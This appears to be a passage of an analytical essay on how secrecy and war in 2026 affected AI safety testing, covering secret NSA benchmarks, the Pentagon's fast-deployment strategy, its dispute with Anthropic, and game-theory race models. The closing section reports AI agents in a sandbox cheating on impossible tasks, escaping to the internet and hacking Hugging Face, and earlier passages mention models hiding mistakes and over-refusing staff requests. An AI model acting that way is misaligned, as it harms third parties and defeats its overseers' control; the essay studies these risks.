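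Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. The other said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Still, a short delay could help if companies and banks used it to replace vulnerable encryption.

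### Should the tests be secret?

The government has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark itself. A public set of hacking tasks, with each model's score, would show criminals which model to use or steal and what to use it for. Developers could also train a model on the published tasks, so its score would no longer be a good measure of its general ability. A developer that wanted to avoid review might train its model to score just below a known threshold.

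Secret review still tests models, and the NSA can compare a model's abilities with hacking methods that the government would never show to an outside evaluator. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency capable of attacking the best models' safeguards in this way. That seems too strong, given CAISI's record of evaluations, but the NSA has far more staff and better tools than CAISI. Openness was already limited before the change. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements between CAISI's parent agency and Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either.

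But these arguments mostly justify hiding the tasks. The British institute published its Mythos results without giving readers a way to repeat the simulated attack. The government could likewise publish the kinds of ability it tests, who makes the decision, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal. The worry that developers will train to the test is also a poor reason to withhold the framework from the public, because the developers have already read it.

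The critics' strongest point is that secret testing could hide unequal treatment. The Next Web argues that classified tests and an undisclosed threshold act as a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. If officials delayed only one of two rival models with similar abilities, the delay could reflect a real difference in the test results or a grudge. This worry had a concrete basis in 2026, because the Pentagon's supply chain label and the June export controls both fell on Anthropic. Nobody has shown that the first decision influenced the second, but a published threshold would have made that suspicion easier to test.

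Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected on social media to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A voluntary scheme depends heavily on public pressure, and people cannot press a company to keep promises they have never seen. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, security researchers outside the government are the most likely to notice, but they cannot examine it.

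The secrecy mostly covered the American government's role in evaluation and did not change private testing, state and European law, or the White House accord. But the government had better access than most outsiders, so the results it withheld were probably among the most informative.

Officials and unnamed sources gave cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft by China as the reasons for these steps, not the war that the United States was fighting with Iran for at least part of this period. None of the steps came from a war between AI powers. An administration that disliked regulation made this much of its testing secret in a few months, without a new law, and the largest developers cooperated. A wartime government could use the same methods.

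The episode is poor evidence that secrecy makes a government lax. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the June shutdown for *The Wall Street Journal*, told PBS it was the first known time that the government had in effect told a leading AI company its models were unsafe for the public. The code-breaking pause also held developers back and hindered some research they wanted to do. In both cases officials worried about what people might do with a model's abilities. No public account describes them holding back a model because it had deceived its testers or pursued aims of its own. Such a case might be among the unexplained rejections, but the government has published nothing to confirm it.

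## What happened to AI testing in the US military around the Iran war?

The Pentagon decided to deploy AI faster, and to treat testing as a possible obstacle, before the war with Iran began. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the new strategy on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war started on 28 February, so the war cannot have caused the decision. But the war showed how heavily the military already relied on a frontier model. It also gave judges a reason not to interfere when the Pentagon punished a developer for limiting the military's use of one.

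### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued the strategy as a six-page memorandum to its senior leaders. Hegseth described the department as moving onto "a wartime footing" and told officials to weigh risks against each other "as if we were at war". This mobilization came before any fighting. He wrote of a race for military AI that would last for the foreseeable future, not of a rivalry with Iran in particular.

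Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A vendor that asked for more time to test a military version could therefore lose business to one that did not. He also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to every contract for AI services, which would stop vendors from forbidding particular military uses.

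Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The words "other policies" imply that testing is itself one of the policies that slow things down. That makes it difficult to read the order more generously, as removing obstacles that keep testers from doing their work.

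Hegseth had the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly to deal with obstacles. The board may waive only requirements that are not in statute, so it cannot waive the laws on operational and live-fire testing. But those laws mainly concern major weapons, and they often would not cover a commercial model added to existing planning software. Department policy, which the board can waive, governs much of the testing of military AI.

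In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It is also the hardest to interpret, because he never defined alignment. If he meant it as AI researchers do, he was accepting the risk of deploying misaligned AI. He may only have meant that offices and policies would not all agree before work went ahead. The memorandum's other two uses of "align" have this bureaucratic sense, which slightly favours the second reading. Under either reading, officials would learn that they should not wait.

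In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to screen out models with ideological tuning. For the programme as a whole, he asked for figures on speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions, but not for a count of errors. He said funding for projects should depend largely on those figures.

### Maven and the first day of the war

The Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines imagery, sensor data and intelligence reports to help military staff find and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that on the first day of the campaign US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets. That was more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over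 38 days.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time anyone spent on each target, since many people work in parallel and planners had presumably prepared some of the list in advance. The military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. How much human review protects anyone depends on what the reviewers do. Kane and Chaudhry point to research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, and think that fluent recommendations with exact coordinates make this bias worse.

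One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role Claude had played, if any, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

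If old intelligence was the main cause, then Minab was not a case of misaligned AI, and testing Claude more thoroughly before the war might have changed nothing, because no test of a model can reveal that a file on a building is years out of date. A trial of the whole system, with real files and tired staff, could have shown how often officers check a recommendation against recent imagery. Operational testing is meant to answer such questions, but the Pentagon's independent test office had lost more than half its civilian staff the year before.

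### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed the military many uses that it forbids other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute over these two limits, mostly through facts that neither side contested.

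In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Michael in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. This was in effect a safety finding, drawn from the company's own training and testing. The objection to surveillance rested partly on similar findings, but also on the view that existing law had not caught up with AI, which is more a political judgement than a test result.

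The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the military used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored the risk of users' requests, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. The war began the next day, with Claude running inside Maven. The Pentagon had banned its other contractors from using Claude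 in Pentagon work while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, a contradiction the company raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. The war mattered most in the decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend one of the designations while they considered the case. They accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm and that its challenge was substantial. They weighed this against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". In 1991, during the bombing of Iraq, Judge Harris had shown similar reluctance in a case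 about soldiers' consent to unapproved drugs.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and held the other designation unlawful. The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which he wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She did not question the Pentagon's right to buy AI from someone else.

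On 25 September the D.C. federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sat on the panel in April, dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the law by openly enforcing limits on how its product is used.

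Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

The government's worry has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some requests from agency staff. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem, but a commander would not want to discover such a refusal during an operation. The D.C. judges also noted that the Pentagon and Anthropic had recently disagreed over whether certain military uses were allowed. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration,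 Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

Still, the penalty went far beyond ending a contract, so a developer that finds its model unready for some military task now has a reason to keep quiet. At Hanford, the Army needed DuPont's engineers and tolerated their arguing, so they could insist on spare fuel channels. The deterrent may be weaker than it looks, since the D.C. judges cited evidence that the refusal had won Anthropic customers. A company that sells mainly to the government would not have that benefit.

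### From one supplier to eight

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Michael has since called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael told journalists on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. Maven had switched months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

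Using several suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one developer's mistakes. It also multiplies the work of evaluation, since each model fails in its own way and the results for Claude do not carry over to its replacements. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not add the testing facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. Describing how the change had gone, Michael said that Maven's operators preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Operators can easily tell which model is faster or which they prefer, but they would probably find a rare and serious error harder to notice.

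### Faster adoption and rigorous testing in one order

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era policy on AI in national security. He ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". He also ordered "rigorous" testing and required that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is close to what researchers mean by alignment.

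Trump put more force behind getting new AI models quickly than behind testing them, though the two aims need not conflict. Agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that new models would arrive quickly. They had the same time to submit standard methods for testing AI. The NSA would help write these methods, and the White House would review them before publishing them "where appropriate". A planned test range for national security AI depends on Congress funding it.

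The memorandum does assign the writing of test methods, so Kane and Chaudhry are slightly too harsh in complaining that it put no office in charge of assurance and directed no funding to it. But the memorandum does not specify who must carry out the tests or who could stop a deployment if a model failed them. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to this memorandum, but the deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

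Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reads the order as a response to that quarrel, and the text supports this reading. The order requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with vendors that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The rule on changes makes sense for safety, since an unannounced update could invalidate earlier test results. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw after delivery could not withdraw the model from military use without the government's approval.

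### The directive on autonomous weapons

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. When the Department of Defense issued the 2023 version, it explained that senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before deployment, in addition to the testing that every weapon receives.

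The 2023 directive already let the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Congress left that power in place but wanted to be told when it was used. The defense act for fiscal 2026 contains a section on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Notification doesn't restore the review, but it lets members of Congress ask why officials skipped it.

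Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks to American troops. He was worried about friendly fire, and raised the possibility that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, which might lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes growing unease in the Senate over the administration's changes. A Senate committee approved detailed rules, while the House version left more to the Pentagon.

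The September deadline passed, and by early December there was no public sign of a revised directive. Unless Hegseth has issued one without announcing it, the 2023 version still applies, including its waiver. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with the organization that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memorandum set near-term deadlines for the new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months before.

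Even a strict directive on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what happened in Iran. Maven recommends targets and people approve them, so as the term is usually read, it is not an autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on what the term covers. An officer who approves targets too quickly to check them meets the requirement for human approval but provides little safeguard.

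### Were the barriers worth keeping?

Kane and Chaudhry think the barriers the Pentagon cleared were "long overdue for removal", and that removing them was necessary but not sufficient. An official described the delays under the old system to Vincent in September. Using Claude on a home computer, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government machines. Many of the rules behind such delays concern security approvals and contracts and have little to do with whether a model is safe.

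They object that the Pentagon has not built what should come next. Testers could examine its older AI systems once, because each did one task and stayed the same, but frontier models do many tasks and change constantly. If an evaluation takes three months and a new version arrives every two months, the military will always have replaced the tested model before the results are ready. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures are out of date, since they come from models of 2025 or earlier, but the wide range is a reason to test each model on the task it will do.

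They also argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. Events in 2026 partly support them. Hegseth's strategy required first demonstrations of its seven priority projects within six months, and the department missed that deadline in July. Removing barriers was evidently not enough to produce results on time, though the missed deadline does not show that testing was the problem.

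The privacy group EPIC says the June memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). GAO's October audit supports a more practical version of this complaint. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office assigned in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had not met for months (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026).

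The war began in February, so it did not empty those posts either. The office may have hired people since then. But this part of the review weakened without any official having to waive anything, so there was no waiver to leave a record.

### What military testers do not examine

All these changes affect the testing of AI for military use, in which testers check whether a system does a particular job with the data and operators it will have in the field. Hegseth's strategy barely affects the review of a model's development, in which developers and outside evaluators examine what the model learned in training, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether it pursues aims that nobody gave it.

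A model can pass one kind of review and fail the other. A model that ranks targets accurately in every trial might still have learned to hide its mistakes, and an honest model might be useless at reading satellite images. Military testers would have trouble detecting that a model hides its mistakes, because they normally receive a finished model and have 30 days to test it.

Outside evaluators may never see the model that the military uses. Claude Gov was a separate product from the public Claude, with different safeguards, and by September the Pentagon was deploying military versions of other companies' models. Published tests of a commercial model are still informative about a closely related military version, but less so if the developer has retrained that version or removed some of its refusals. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum requires independent evaluators to repeat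 the tests on the military version.

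## Would a war between AI powers remove more?

Iran does not develop frontier models, so the United States could test its own for an extra month without falling behind its enemy. In a war with China, American officials would have to consider that the same delay could let China gain ground. Such a war would probably reduce independent evaluation and publication more than the Iran war did, although armies would still have good reasons to check that their models work.

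### The case that it would

Some strategists expect companies or governments to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, and think it would let its owner overpower any rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows how a government with this belief could accept a danger to everyone. In the paper's example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of such a system if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. Building it then looks safer. Officials could use the same reasoning to justify skipping a safety test.

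*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Testing delays use up a larger share of a short lead. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, as one of Reuters' sources suggested, delaying deployment for the 30 days of early access under the June 2026 order would use up a third of that lead.

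Models and research methods would also become targets for theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Security officers would want fewer people to have access, and outside testers would be easy to remove because most depend on voluntary agreements.

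Katzke and Futerman give another reason for secrecy. If China could not steal the work of an American superintelligence project, it might attack the project's data centres instead. The United States would therefore want to hide how close the project was to success. A published test report could reveal how close it was.

Neither side could see the other's safety review. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that military rivals know little about how widely the other uses AI or how much human oversight it keeps, and lack stable channels for reporting incidents. An American official who wanted to skip a test could say that the Chinese had surely skipped it, and nobody could disprove it.

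### How a race cuts precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

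Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can afford without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, its safety level is

s = Δ/e,

up to the maximum of 1. Between complete enemies, a lead of 0.2 therefore gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. A war would raise enmity, and an attack on the leader's data centres could shorten its lead.

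In the model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. Secrecy about progress could therefore reduce the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues concede that it can also prevent the teams from building trust. Secrecy about safety review has no such advantage, since a state that cannot tell whether a rival tests its models will tend to assume that it doesn't.

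These figures are too extreme to serve as forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow work down, but the spare fuel channels that DuPont included at Hanford as a precaution kept the project from falling behind.

### Two states and a skipped test

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler game to show why two countries might both skip tests although each would prefer that neither did. The numbers here are illustrative. The winner of the race gets 10 points and the other country gets 2. If both test fully, or both skip tests, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips, its chance rises to 80%. A country that skips tests also creates a 40% chance of an accident in which each country loses 2.5 points, an average loss of 1 point each.

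If both countries test, each can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

A country that skips alone can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4,

and its rival only 2.6. If both skip, each gets 6 − 1 = 5. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, since 7.4 beats 6 and 5 beats 2.6. Both countries therefore skip and end up with 5, when they could have had 6.

If an accident instead means a loss of 8 points, the difference between winning and losing, the average loss rises to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. The result then depends on who suffers the accident. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries do. The last column shows the result if each country suffers only from its own accidents.

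| Choices | Minor accident, harms both | Accident as bad as defeat, harms both | Accident as bad as defeat, harms only a country that skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One skips | 7.4 for that country, 2.6 for its rival | 5.2 for that country, 0.4 for its rival | 5.2 for that country, 3.6 for its rival |
| Both skip | 5 each | 2.8 each | 2.8 each |

When a serious accident would harm both countries, neither gains by being the only one to skip testing, so both can keep testing as long as each trusts the other to do the same. But a country that expects its rival to skip testing will skip it too, because it faces the accident risk either way, and skipping improves its chance of winning. When an accident would harm only the country that caused it, each country does better by testing, whatever its rival does.

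The general condition for skipping to pay is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where x is the careful country's chance of winning against a hasty one, A and B are the values of coming first and second, and c is the average cost of an accident. In the example the left side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Fear of an accident is therefore not enough on its own. If an accident is as bad as defeat but has only a 20% chance of happening, its average cost is 1.6 and both countries still skip.

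In wartime, the difference between the last two columns could decide which tests continue. A targeting system that mistakes friendly tanks for enemy ones mostly harms the army using it, so that army has a reason to test it even if the enemy tests nothing. An AI that escaped everyone's control would harm both sides, and each could tell itself that its own caution would make little difference.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the older race model by letting a catastrophe be worse than defeat. Each state in the model either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses development. Suppose two states are evenly matched enemies and fairly sure what it takes to win. A state that trusted the other to pause would also pause if it judged a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it expected the other to race,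 it would pause only if that ratio were above about 8.9. A war would destroy most of the trust that the lower threshold depends on.

Roussel and colleagues are nevertheless fairly hopeful, because surveys, expert statements and new safety institutes suggest that governments increasingly see the danger. Some of this evidence is out of date. One of their examples is Biden's testing order, which Trump had already revoked.

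### The case that it would not

War gives the military its own reason to test AI models, because a model that doesn't follow orders or reports false enemy positions is useless to a general. But the people who buy the software don't use it in combat. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, finds that procurement officials and contractors had made development choices that made users more likely to fail.

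Developers would also still have civilian and allied customers. A bank or a European hospital wants to know how a model performed in tests, and it can buy from someone else if the developer stops publishing the results. After the Iran war began, developers kept releasing and documenting models, and the British institute published its Mythos results. Rendall and colleagues also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports on the model's tests, and OpenAI's August report on an incident in which its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. METR published an independent investigation of that incident. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since Iran had no models that could overtake American ones.

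A war can give the state more testers and more legal power. Officials who now depend on developers' goodwill could order them to submit their models, much as the wartime penicillin committee made doctors report results in return for the drug. The government could also protect a model from theft better than a company can, which would weaken one argument for excluding outsiders. But the Pentagon has cut its own test office, so it is uncertain whether officials would use their powers this way.

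The fighting might even slow AI development. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make war over the island more likely. A blockade would cut off chips to both American and Chinese developers, and attacks on power stations or data centres would reduce the computing power they already have. With fewer new models, evaluators would have more time for each. However, testing also requires chips, and armies would probably claim many of the remaining ones. A shortage also wouldn't stop officials from rushing existing models into use.

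The objections are convincing for tests of whether a model does its job, because the army, the developer and the customer all want those tests. They are weaker for independent evaluation and publication, which help the public and other researchers but can look like security leaks to a government at war.

### How well does the atomic bomb comparison fit?

The US Army ran one bomb programme and controlled everything it produced. Frontier models come from several companies, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. To control review as Groves did, a government would first have to take control of the companies. In one possible route described by Hastings-Woodhouse, the president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a single government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether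 this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The bomb was also only a weapon, with no civilian users who might notice its faults. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the comparison partly because AI "is not itself a weapon" but a means of supporting decisions or automating tasks. Public models therefore get some scrutiny from ordinary users, who cannot examine versions made for the military. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy. If they are right, the comparison would fit such a project much better than it fits today's models.

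The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no one can do a similar calculation for a frontier model. Developers can reward a model for how it behaves in training, but they largely do not know why it behaves that way, as Rendall and colleagues explain. A closed group of experts would have less theory to rely on than Bethe and Konopinski had, so excluding outsiders would probably do more harm.

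A complete loss of outside review is less likely than it was in 1942, because companies rather than an army are developing AI, and because AI is a tool rather than a weapon. But such a loss would be more dangerous, because scientists understand AI less well than they understood the physics of the atomic bomb.

### Proposals for a single national project

Some people expect the government to centralize AI anyway. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He also thought the country should race to stay ahead so that it could use part of a large lead to make superintelligence safe. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review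 Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Merging teams also usually reduces the danger in that model, and a national project would stop American companies from racing one another. But Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume both that China would not attack before the project succeeded and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for precautions. In a war between closely matched powers, when officials would most want such a project, the lead might also be too short to give up any of it for safety.

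Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop a government project from training new models. This would be much stronger than anything the Manhattan Project had, though it would still be internal review.

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence. They argue that the government would have to build it quickly, in secret and without public input, and that even a successful project would give a few people enough power to threaten American democracy.

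Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, made a broader argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Washington think tank CNAS. He accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, but expected it to lose control of some of what it created. "Deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents," he wrote, adding that rivals who copied the technology would probably spend less on safety. He therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents. Danzig does not oppose military AI, and says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Pentagon has had its wake-up call and now needs to "get out of bed".

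Khlaaf and Myers West object to using an arms race as an excuse for low standards. They point out that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the first formal methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now do both and cite competition with China to justify greater risks.

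Their history is good evidence against the view that rivalry always weakens safety. But it is somewhat selective, because the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its worst accident estimates during the same arms race.

### The Chinese side

Less is publicly known about how China reviews frontier models than about how the United States does. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of this review concerns forbidden political content. The rules do not cover models that a developer does not offer to the public, so they provide little protection against a rushed military system.

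Chinese developers have also released many of their best models with open weights, which lets foreign researchers test them without asking permission. But according to CNAS, Beijing has announced draft export controls that could mark a move away from open models. If China fully adopted them, American evaluators could lose their best way to examine Chinese systems.

It is also unclear whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that it is, and cite research that traces the story of a race mainly to American sources, including technology companies with an interest in it. But Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan may differ from the Chinese government's, but American officials may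 act before finding out how closely the two agree.

The Fudan researchers see a United States government that leaves industry mostly alone but wants to see frontier models early and control their use in national security, rather than one simply moving from deregulation to regulation. They note that the June 2026 memorandum on national security AI provides for a classified annex, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how American rules on autonomous weapons and human oversight will change. They expect other countries to respond to faster American deployment by speeding up their own. The researchers may not speak for China's leaders, but their views suggest that American secrecy about safety could encourage the Chinese haste that American officials fear.

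### Three kinds of conflict

A short regional war, lasting weeks or a few months, would probably leave most evaluation in place. The government would have little time to take over companies or build secret laboratories. It could still exclude foreign testers overnight, as the Commerce Department's directive did in June 2026, and developers might delay reports about models that the military was using. Judges would be reluctant to interfere during the fighting. Much of this could return to normal afterwards if the companies still owned their models. If the war was over Taiwan, the chip shortage could last much longer than the fighting.

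In a long war between great powers, officials would have both the time and the motive to centralize. Staff with security clearances would probably take over evaluation of the best models, and publication about those models would mostly stop. Congress might learn as little as it did about the atomic bomb, or a few members might receive secret briefings. Companies would probably go on publishing tests of the weaker models they sold to the public. A long war does give faults time to appear, and someone may correct them, as happened after the Truman Committee's inquiry at Lockland. A serious AI accident might not allow as much time to correct the fault.

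A cold war would weaken safety review more slowly than open war. Without heavy fighting, courts and journalists could keep working, and the state could train a large body of professional evaluators. It might set strict numerical limits on risk, as Starr proposed for nuclear power. But most of the evaluation results for the strongest models would probably be secret, and new secrecy rules could stay in force for decades, as the Invention Secrecy Act has, because no peace treaty would end them.

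A cold war seems the most likely of the three. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with another nuclear power just to stop its AI work, unless one of them seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. A cold war would also require the smallest change from 2026, when the American government was already reviewing frontier models largely in secret.

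## Would losing outside review make misaligned AI harder to catch?

Losing outside review would probably let more misaligned AI go unnoticed, but how much more depends on how differently outsiders and developers look for problems. The record from 2025 and 2026 is short and mostly concerns two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders sometimes found a problem first, but more often they gave a developer a reason to search its own files.

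### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, used flaws in the store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

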